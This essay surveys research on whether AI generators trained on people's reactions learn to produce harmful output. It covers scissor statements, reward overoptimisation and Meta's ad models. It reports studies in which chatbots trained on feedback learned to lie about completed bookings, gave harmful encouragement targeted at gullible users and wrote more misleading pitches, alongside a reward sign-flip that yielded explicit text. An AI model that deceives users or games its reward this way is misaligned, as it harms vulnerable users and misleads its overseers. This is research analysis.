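# AI systems that learn to produce more harmful outputs, and whether their growth can be extrapolated

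## The idea of a generator that learns to do harm

A generator is an AI system that produces outputs such as text, images or actions. Its developers can record people's reactions to those outputs, such as votes, clicks, ratings or changes of opinion. This record is called the response signal, and developers can use it to train the system further. If the training rewards outputs that draw strong reactions, and harmful outputs draw them, the generator may learn to do harm without anyone asking it to.

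An early and much-discussed version of this idea is the short story "Sort by Controversial", published on 30 October 2018 by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs under that pen name. Its narrator works for a company that trains neural networks on Reddit, a forum site where users vote posts up or down and can sort them by how evenly the votes divide. In the excerpt that accompanies a later audio version, the company's motive is that "Controversy sells", and a programmer named Shiri tests the network on an archive of 1.7 billion comments (Alexander, 2021). It produces contentious scenarios about American politics. The staff then try it on themselves. In the scene that the website Boing Boing reprinted, the program generates a statement about how the company should design its own software. The narrator finds the proposal so plainly terrible that he suspects Shiri of not knowing what "true"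 and "false" mean, while Shiri thinks it describes roughly what they are already doing. They take it to two senior colleagues, who disagree in the same way, and soon all four are fighting.

Readers adopted the name "scissor statement" for such a sentence. LessWrong's *scissors statements* defines it as "a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreements". In the story, though, each reader must also find the statement obviously true or obviously false, and be baffled that anyone could see it otherwise.

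For the plot to work, a program must be able to predict how divisive a text will be, and those predictions must be usable for writing new divisive text. The limit on how divisive text can be must also be high enough that a machine can start far worse quarrels than people already start on their own.

### Predicting which posts divide people

Prediction is the easiest of these to check because Reddit users can downvote a post as well as upvote it, while most forums record only approval. Reddit flags a comment as controversial when it has many upvotes and a nearly equal number of downvotes. In *Anger Breeds Controversy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) found that about 3% of comments were flagged, on average, across 90 popular subreddits (Reddit's topic forums).

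Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, ranked posts within each of six subreddits by the percentage of their votes that were upvotes. They labelled the bottom quarter controversial and the top quarter non-controversial, discarded the middle half, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Using only the words of the post, their chosen model was right about 64% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained to predict popularity did worse at the same task, so the classifier had learned something about what divides readers, not only what gets their attention.

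That edge is real but modest, and it comes from a version of the task with the ambiguous cases removed. The "controversial" posts were also not very controversial by the story's standards, since they averaged about two or more upvotes for every downvote.

The cues also didn't transfer well between forums. The phrase "my parents" was associated with controversy in a personal finance forum but with its absence in a relationships forum. Hessel and Lee trained a classifier on posts and their first hour of discussion in AskWomen. When they tested it on AskMen, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 55.8%, a loss of nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

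*X-Posts Explained* (Guimarães and Weikum, 2021) examines a related problem in four subreddits, on US politics, world news, relationships and soccer. It uses the first four posts in a chain of replies to predict whether a later one will be flagged as controversial or fall to a score of −4 or lower. The classifiers scored between 0.71 and 0.80 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, and those trained on 2016 data did about as well on 2017 data. The strongest predictor was the presence of such a post earlier in the chain, while strong language helped little with prediction.

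So divisiveness can be predicted weakly, and much of that predictability comes from quarrels persisting once they have begun. Newer language models would probably beat these classifiers, but some of what determines a post's reception is not in the text. Hessel and Lee point to sudden news events and to which users happen to be online. The votes are also a poor measure of harm. Guimarães and Weikum found that posts often drew a bad reception for being off topic or for mentioning a much-debated footballer, Lionel Messi, so a generator that learned from this signal might write posts that are unpopular but harmless.

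### Asking a chatbot for scissor statements

Turning a predictor into a generator requires pairing it with a program that writes and using the predicted scores to decide which drafts to keep or reinforce. Neither of these two studies did this, as both were meant to help moderators. In *Real Life Sort by Controversial*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a user skipped the predictor and asked the free version of ChatGPT for scissor statements.

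The chatbot explained the concept and wrote a guide to contentious tweets, recommending bold assertions, emotional language and a contrast between in-group and out-group. It then listed statements on ten social issues, including gun control, vaccination and whether billionaires should exist. The user asked for first-person versions, then angrier ones, then ones in which the speaker disagrees with a friend or relative. In the gun control example, a brother shows off his new assault rifle. Two further batches were for LessWrong readers. The first covered subjects like cryonics and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The second was meant to challenge the limits of their worldview and covered subjects like emotional intelligence and art.

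The statements did not impress readers. One described them as "just taking a side in well known controversies using somewhat obnoxious language". Another found the ones written for LessWrong rather boring and already agreed with most of them. A commenter blamed the chatbot's tendency to give the most generic acceptable answer. The user had never thought these were the best possible examples, and later spent an hour refining one statement but reported that it "didn't get much sharper".

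This is a weak test of the story. The readers knew what was coming, nobody counted votes, and the model was GPT-3.5 or perhaps GPT-4o (the commenters were not sure), both of which newer models have long since surpassed. More importantly, the experiment did not test the story's mechanism, because it had no predictor and the chatbot never received feedback about which statements had worked on anybody.

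The idea that the effect has no near ceiling met the most resistance. In *Sort By Controversial* (2019), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, one commenter objected that the story reverses cause and effect. In this commenter's view, Americans were already divided when the football player Colin Kaepernick knelt, and the kneeling gave them a symbol. Another argued that a true scissor would have to cut across existing ideologies, like the photograph of a dress that looked blue to some people and gold to others, and could not imagine a political statement that did so. If they are right, a generator can find a society's existing divisions but cannot create new ones, and the depth of those divisions limits the effect.

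Harm would still be possible. A different commenter in the same thread pointed out that some ways of framing a dispute turn it tribal, and that people and systems already have an incentive to find and spread them, with or without supernatural sentences. There is some evidence that a divisive comment can deepen a division as well as reveal it. Chen and colleagues compared the comments before and after a controversial one and found that the later comments were usually angrier, although the size and even the direction of the change depended on the forum. This comparison can't establish that the controversial comment caused the change, since the discussion may have been getting angrier anyway.

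### How a language model learns

Most of the generators relevant to this question are language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A computer writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training the model means adjusting them.

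Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, across trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions, so that a model that could only continue text begins to behave like an assistant.

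Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model writes its own outputs, each output receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come directly from people or from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would react.

Suppose a chatbot posts comments on a forum and earns one point whenever somebody replies, whether or not the comment is insulting. At first 95% of its comments are calm and draw a reply one time in ten, while 5% are insulting and draw a reply four times in ten. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.115 points per comment. Any shift towards insults raises the average, until every comment is an insult and the average is 0.4. The reward then stops rising unless the chatbot happens on another kind of comment that draws even more replies.

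Claims about how fast AI improves are usually stated as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has doubling time d reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) after time t. With a doubling time of six months, it grows fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five years. Charts of such growth tend to use a logarithmic scale, on which 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is steeper for a shorter doubling time and easy to extend. Some quantities cannot keep growing this way because they have a maximum. If a message changes the minds of 10% of its readers, three doublings bring the figure to 80%, and a fourth would take it past 100%.

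### What counts as harm, and what is growing

A harmful output is a text, image or action that leaves people worse off, whether by deceiving them, exploiting them, turning them against one another or breaking into their computers. An output is not harmful just because it provokes a strong reaction. Hessel and Lee point out that controversy can be good for a community when the subject deserves a spirited debate. People also benefit from a message that persuades them of something true and useful.

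Harm is sometimes the goal, as when a fraudster rewards a generator for each victim who hands over a password. In other cases it is a side effect of pursuing approval, clicks or sales. The forum chatbot's owner wanted lively discussion, and Alexander's company wanted to sell controversy, not to wreck its own office. Owners who did not want the harm may change the reward once they discover it, although the figures on their dashboards will have been improving until then. The fraudster has no reason to change anything, so somebody else has to intervene.

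It also helps to keep apart what a system can do, what it tends to do unprompted, and what damage results in the world: its capability, its propensity and the realised harm. The LessWrong transcript shows a capability, that of writing inflammatory tweets to roughly the standard of ordinary political Twitter. It also contains a small sign of propensity. The user asked for divisive statements without specifying a side, and one reader noticed that all the political ones came out left-wing. (That the chatbot complied at all bothered some readers more than the statements did. One of them argued that its safety training had worked only against the particular harms its developers had thought to train against.)

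One case of realised harm occurred on changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Ho (2025) reported that researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI bots there for months to study the influence of AI on opinions. Users had been arguing in good faith with software that they took for people, and some called the experiment "violating" and "shameful", according to a news account in the AI Incident Database. The researchers chose the deception, so the episode is not evidence that the bots had any tendency of their own to deceive.

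People also use the word "growth" for three separate processes. Within a training run, one system gets better at earning its reward over hours or weeks, as the forum chatbot did when it climbed from 0.115 to 0.4. Between generations, a developer replaces one model with a stronger one, built with more computing power, more data or better methods. Capability can rise this way over months and years even if nobody trains the models on human reactions. Finally, use of a system can grow without the system improving. A system that misleads 2 in every 1,000 readers misleads 2,000 people when a million read it and 20,000 when ten million do.

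A rising count of incidents could reflect any of these. A doubling time calculated from successive models doesn't measure how fast a single system learns from its audience, which is what the story describes.

How fast can a generator improve when it learns from people's reactions? How far past the last data point do the measured curves for persuasion and for breaking into computers hold? Would the growth stop because of the limits of the audience, the limits of the training method, or a person's decision to change the reward?

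## How a generator learns from people's reactions, and why the gains slow

After developers train a generator on people's reactions to its outputs, they can collect reactions to its new outputs and train it again. How fast the generator improves depends on the gain from each round and on how many people's reactions each round uses.

### One turn of the loop

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that the AI company Anthropic ran with paid workers. A worker typed a message to a language model, saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from there. Each choice was one item of the response signal. In other loops, an advertiser can compare how often people click on two versions of an advertisement, or a developer who wants persuasive text can compare how far two messages shift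 people's opinions.

The developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons. It is usually a language model whose last layer returns a single number, the score, instead of probabilities for the next token. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula, gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the outputs' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the probability of the choices people made.

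With a reward model, developers can score outputs that no person has seen, and they can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the generator produces n outputs and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. In reinforcement learning, they train the generator, using the scores as rewards. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, gave the workers the new model, and updated both the generator and the reward model roughly once a week. The workers preferred the models from these repeated rounds to models trained once on a fixed set of comparisons.

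### The objective, and its sign

Reinforcement learning of this kind usually maximises the average, over prompts x and the generator's outputs y, of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π is the generator in training and π_ref is the original generator. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over π's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those it learned from, and a generator that moves too far from the original may produce strange text that happens to score well.

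The forum chatbot began with 5% insults and earned 0.4 points for an average insult and 0.1 for an average calm comment. A version that only insults people has a KL divergence from the original of ln(1/0.05), or about 3. The mixture that maximizes the objective gives each kind of comment its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. As the penalty's weight β falls from 0.3 to 0.1 to 0.05, the share of insults in this mixture rises from one in eight to about half to more than 95%. The penalty limits how far the chatbot moves towards insults, but it would limit a move towards politeness in the same way, because no term in the objective refers to harm.

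Whether the loop trains harm or harmlessness can depend on a single plus or minus sign. Some of Anthropic's workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, and Bai and colleagues told them to choose the more harmful of two replies. To train a harmless assistant, the developers must count the chosen reply as the worse one. If they count it as the better one, the same ratings and algorithm train the generator to do harm. OpenAI made this kind of reversal by accident in 2019. The ratings may even be better suited to training harm than harmlessness, because each conversation continued from the worse reply, so later comparisons were between bad replies and worse ones. Bai and colleagues thought such data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

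A training loop can also favour harm when every sign in its reward is correct. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness ratings did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, because a helpful answer to a question about robbing a bank is a harmful one. Generators trained on helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful outputs than those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

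### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n selection is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose that the effects of a generator's outputs on people follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the developers can measure each effect without error. The best of n outputs then lies this far above the average output:

| Outputs produced (n) | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain from the last tenfold increase | KL divergence |
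|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | – | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 8.21 |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds less to the lead than the one before, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly. About one output in 100 lies more than 2.3 standard deviations above the average, one in 1,000 more than 3.1, and one in 10,000 more than 3.7. For very large n, the lead grows like √(2 ln n), which rises without limit, but extremely slowly.

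This slowdown depends on the bell curve. Some reactions probably have heavier tails, such as the number of times people share a post, where a rare success can be shared many thousands of times as often as a typical post. The best of n samples from such a distribution can grow as a power of n. If it grew as the square root, for example, each tenfold increase in n would roughly triple the result, and selection would keep producing large gains for much longer. The proportion of readers who change their minds cannot grow this way for long, since it cannot exceed 100%.

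The last column of the table comes from the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound on the true divergence and not always the exact value. For example, if a generator writes the same sentence every time, choosing among a thousand copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero. For a generator with varied outputs, the formula is a convenient measure of how strongly the developers have selected among them.

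### When a higher score stops helping

In practice the developers choose outputs by the reward model's score, which only predicts the true effect. If the score equals the true effect plus random noise, choosing the highest score favors outputs with lucky noise as well as those with a large true effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when both are normally distributed, the apparent gain divides between true effect and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has, on average, a score about 3.5 standard deviations of the true effect above the mean, but a true effect only about 1.8 above it.

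Noise of this sort makes the gains smaller but doesn't reverse them. The true effect does fall, however, if developers optimise far enough against the reward model, and this is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training examples, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which readers lose patience.

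Measuring this with real people would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the people. It supplied the preferences in 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs, optimised a generator against the small models, and used the large one to see what had really happened. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward followed

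d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods (this β is unrelated to the β in the training objective). Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Suppose, for example, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. Under selection, the true reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 150. Choosing the best of 10 outputs already gives a reward of 0.83, while choosing the best of 10,000 gives 0.81, so generating a thousand times as many outputs gives a slightly worse result. At d = 4, which takes about 24 million outputs, the entire gain is gone. The reward model's score keeps rising over most of this range, so a developer who watches only that score will not notice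 the decline.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, the same constants put the peak at d = e³, about 20, and the return to zero at about 55. This does not make reinforcement learning the better method, because the real constants differ and it uses far more KL divergence for a given improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal predicted scores, the results looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

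Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. The larger models had a smaller β, and more comparisons raised the true reward once there were about 2,000 of them. With fewer, the reward models barely beat guessing. The KL penalty only had the effect of stopping the training early and did not raise the true reward available at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger generator started from a better position and gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

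The same problem affects some newer methods that skip the reward model and train the generator directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well too, but a simple quadratic in d had a similar error. GPT-4, another language model, did the judging in place of people.

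These curves also describe fairly weak systems. Gao and colleagues did not expect their generators to be able to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that the formulas may not hold for systems that can.

### Meta's ad-text model

Meta has applied the loop to real customers. Its advertising tool includes a language model that suggests several rewrites of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of this model, AdLlama, to write text that people click on.

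Jiang and colleagues took their response signal from earlier tests in which advertisers ran several human-written texts with the same picture and target audience. Only the text differed within each test, so a difference in clicks is evidence about the text's effect. They kept texts with at least 2,000 views, formed about 7 million pairs, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) in each pair as preferred.

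The reward model trained on these pairs picked the better text 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If effects and errors were both normally distributed, that accuracy would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.22 between predicted and measured effect. The best of 100 texts by predicted score would then lie about 0.55 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 2.5 if the predictions were perfect. Labeling errors explain part of the low accuracy. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 views measure the rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so many pairs must have had the wrong text marked as preferred.

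Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a generator with 7 billion parameters. They added a length penalty to the objective given above because the model tended to write longer and longer advertisements. The model still overoptimised, with its score rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They dealt with this by checking the generator against a second reward model, trained on different data, and asking a few people to judge samples, then using the results to decide which version from the training run to keep.

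The trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or a model that only imitated a set of selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The size of this increase is considerably uncertain, since the standard error implies a range from under 1% to about 13%.

Better writing may not account for all of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their texts, and Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that do best, so the platform was also selecting among n texts, with a larger n for the AdLlama group. The trial measured clicks. It did not measure purchases, which were too rare to learn from, or harm. An advertisement that draws more clicks may be clearer or more misleading, and the click-through rate does not distinguish between the two.

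This result measures one turn of the loop, using old data. Jiang and colleagues name as a limitation that the generator never learned from reactions to its own advertisements. Ten turns that each raised the click-through rate by 6.7% would nearly double it, to about 5.9%, but other experiments have found diminishing returns.

### How many reactions further progress takes

The obvious remedy for overoptimisation is to ask people again. Once the generator has moved, the developers collect reactions to its new outputs and fit a new reward model, which is then reliable in the region where the generator now is. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the sum is

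d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high. With the illustrative constants, four rounds put it at a distance of about 80 instead of 20. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, fresh data would bring steady progress for as long as people kept supplying it. Gao and colleagues expected this calculation to fail when the rounds became too short.

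Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of feedback and training, using a large reward model in place of people. They ran four rounds and collected preferences on 1,000 prompts in each. Fresh data helped: in the first round the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in later rounds it stayed positive. But most of the methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them. The best results came from training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the generator from its original state each round. A generator that had already overoptimised was hard to repair with further rounds.

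This is far from the steady progress in the formula, though the experiment was small. Its four rounds produced 4,000 comparisons, only about twice the number at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to learn anything. With a hundred times the data, the plateau might have come later.

How much later is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K cannot exceed

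σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs' true effects and p is the fraction of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is close to best-of-n selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and nothing is known about the rest, so the generator cannot be expected to do better than the best of those 2M. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. The formula also tells developers when to stop. Pushing K well beyond the logarithm of the number of comparisons gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

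The proof assumes that every output's effect is independent of every other's, which is unrealistic because real reward models generalise from the reaction to one insult to the likely reaction to another. So Aouad and colleagues also trained real reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, made by a 70-billion-parameter model, and tested them on new prompts. For each reward model, they found the n at which best-of-n selection worked best. The highest true reward followed the square root of log M closely, and a straight line in M fitted much worse. For the smallest reward model, they couldn't distinguish the square root of log M from plain log M, but in either case a tenfold increase in reactions raises the highest true reward only modestly.

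All these comparisons were between outputs picked without regard to what the reward model still had to learn. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead picked outputs the reward model was uncertain about. For each prompt, the generator wrote sixteen replies. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted which reply would win in each possible pair, and the system collected an answer for the pair on which their predictions differed most. It updated the generator and the reward model after every 64 answers. With fewer than 20,000 answers, it matched a conventional method that had used 200,000.

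Asghari and colleagues also project that a million answers would achieve what the conventional method needs a billion to achieve, a thousandfold saving. That figure requires extending the conventional method's curve from 200,000 answers, where the data end, to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many. The tenfold saving was measured, though again with a reward model in place of people.

An efficiency gain of this kind speeds up development more than it raises the level the generator eventually reaches. A developer who needs 20,000 reactions instead of 200,000 can finish a round in a tenth of the time. But if progress follows the square root of log M, making 200,000 reactions as informative as 2 million raises that square root by only 9%.

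Some of the best evidence from real people again comes from Meta. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* that generating text has become so cheap that testing it is now the bottleneck. In their main experiment, a language model wrote variants of human-written promotional emails, a reward model ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write more. Neither model's parameters changed. After human review, 40 of these texts and 10 human-written ones went out to 5.1 million recipients in three batches. In the later batches, more recipients received the texts that seemed most likely to be the best.

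The best AI text got 45.1% more opens than the best human one, and two further experiments gave leads of 46.7% and 36.2%. Some of that lead comes from having more AI texts, since the best of 40 texts should beat the best of 10 even if the same person wrote them all. The leads are still large compared with the 6.7% for AdLlama, and the live test was essential to finding them. The reward model ranked the winning text 19th, and the text it ranked first came 43rd out of 50 in the test. Of the six AI texts that beat the best human one, none were in the model's top ten and five were in its top thirty.

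Lee and colleagues also tested having the language model refine its texts more than once without collecting new reactions from people. They scored the results with a second reward model, trained on separate experiments. The score was 0.36 above the starting point after one round of refinement, but only 0.22 above it after two rounds and 0.16 after three, so only the first round helped.

The number of people a test needs grows with the inverse square of the difference between the texts' response rates. In a simulation based on the emails' measured open rates, about 10,000 recipients were enough to find a text that beat the best human one. Smaller differences can require many more. Telling a click-through rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%, so that the gap is twice its standard error, takes about 60,000 views of each text, and a gap half as large takes about 240,000.

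As a generator improves, selection tends to produce smaller gains, and the developers need more people to detect each one, which slows progress further. Facebook has enough views to continue for a long time, but a fraudster with a list of 10,000 addresses would run out of people after the first large gains, unless simulated people could supply some of the reactions.

### An audience that changes

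The experiments that measured overoptimisation used a fixed model in place of the public, and it always gave the same text the same score. But people's reactions change with experience. A reader who has answered ten insulting comments may ignore the eleventh, and somebody who has fallen for a fake invoice will look harder at the next one. Developers would then be optimising for a target that changes during training.

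Suppose that readers tire of the forum chatbot's insults, so that the reply rate falls from 40% by a tenth of its value each week. After about 13 weeks, insults get no more replies than calm comments. A chatbot that has stopped learning will keep posting insults anyway, while one that is still learning will go back to calm comments or find a new kind of provocation.

More generally, suppose each turn of the loop adds g points to the generator's advantage, while people's adaptation removes a fraction δ of the advantage they have already encountered. The advantage levels off at g/δ, where each turn adds as much as adaptation removes. If a monthly turn adds 1 point and adaptation removes a tenth of the advantage each month, it levels off at 10 points. Even then, the developers may still be improving their generator every month, and comparing each new version with the last would show the improvement.

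A flat response signal does not prove that the outputs have stopped getting worse. If readers become hardened to insults, the generator may need ever nastier insults to get the same number of replies, so the harm to readers could rise while the signal stays level. The generator's task could also get easier. Chen and colleagues found that comments were usually angrier after a controversial one, and if angry readers are easier to provoke, milder insults would draw as many replies.

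As audiences adapt, old data also becomes less useful. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training on every comparison they had collected, but the preferences of their stand-in for the public never changed. Real people may stop reacting as they did a year ago, in which case developers have to choose between a large, outdated dataset and a small, recent one. Lee and colleagues faced a related problem because their audiences differed by campaign and season, so they compared texts only within the same experiment.

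None of these studies measured how quickly people adapt to a generator that is learning from them. AdLlama's 6.7% is an average over ten weeks, so it could be the same whether the effect was fading or growing. The generator's advantage depends on how quickly people adapt relative to how often it is updated. If adaptation still removes a tenth of the advantage each month, but the generator gains a point every week rather than every month, the advantage levels off at about 40 points instead of 10. To reach that level, the developers would need new reactions every week, and each update would have to add as much as the first.

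## Cases in which training on reactions increased harm

A training run can finish overnight, which is faster than audiences adapt. In 2019, a run at OpenAI finished while the researchers were asleep, and in the morning they found that their language model wrote only what its raters disliked most.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a more positive tone. Paid workers supplied the response signal by picking the best of four continuations of each passage. Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own this would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty too. In effect, the training now maximised

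−r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

so the generator looked for the worst-rated text that still read like natural English.

Workers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing innocent passages. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". They suggested that future systems include a version of the Andon cord used in Toyota's factories, so that any rater could stop a training run that was going wrong.

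The harm was mild. The model found the worst item on a list of bad outputs that people had already written down.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise text, and a milder problem arose without any bug. Workers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for one collection of texts and 84% for another, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Copying kept the summaries accurate, so it did little damage. The researchers suspected that some workers looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy, and that the model had learned to pass this check.

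### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

Users' thumbs-up ratings cost less to collect than paid workers' judgements, and a chatbot can more easily win them with bad advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, they updated the chatbot using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, then repeated the process.

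The experiments used four settings. In the first, users describe a harmful urge and want encouragement. In the second, the chatbot tries to make a booking with a tool that returns an error the user cannot see. In the third, users are undecided about doing something risky, and they give higher ratings later in the conversation if they go ahead. In the fourth, users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

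Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged a chef who had given up heroin to take "a small hit" before a restaurant critic's visit. It said it had booked a table when the reservation system was down. It also suggested that an organ transplant patient could take a break from their anti-rejection drug.

The simulated users rewarded such harmful answers by design. The experiment tested whether a model that almost never gave them would learn to do so through training, and the ordinary random variation in its outputs was enough for this to happen.

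Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the first setting exploitable. The chatbot received notes on each user's history that portrayed the user as either gullible or independent. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the gullible users and to treat the rest well. When a user named Mateo admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife, the chatbot praised the independent version of him for his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible version that his staff and family were weak and incompetent, and that his wife needed to be more submissive.

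The chatbot learns to target gullible users because this raises its average reward. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point from a gullible user and loses one point with anyone else. If 2% of users are gullible, giving it to everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per user, while giving it only to the gullible gains 0.02. That gain is very small, but no penalty in training offsets it as long as the chatbot can tell the two groups apart.

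Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. On standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable scored about the same as the original model.

Two safeguards gave mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on those tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead avoided bad ratings in a subtler way that the filter missed. It talked users out of booking, for example by agreeing that a film festival's subtitles would be tiring.

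This experiment offers little evidence of continuing growth. The researchers trained each model until its reward stopped rising, so there was no further improvement to measure. They also tried rewarding the chatbot over conversations of up to ten turns, which might have taught it longer schemes, but training became unstable and the harm was no greater.

### Competing for customers, voters and attention

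Training can increase deception even when the simulated users aren't designed to be exploitable. In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), two models with 8 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty people with different life stories. Each of them compared two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose the message they liked better.

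The simplest form of training taught the models to imitate the messages that most of the audience chose. A second form also taught them to predict the audience's written thoughts, and its average win rate was slightly higher. The table shows results for the second form. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, flagged a message as misleading.

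| Task | Model | Win rate | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both models, both forms of training and all five measures, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

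The rises are smaller than the best-known figures suggest. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation amounts to about three more misleading posts in every hundred. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs one trained model's gain with another's rise in deception, so the table keeps each model's figures together. Human annotators checked only 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts for each measure, too few to show whether it wrongly flags one honest message in a hundred.

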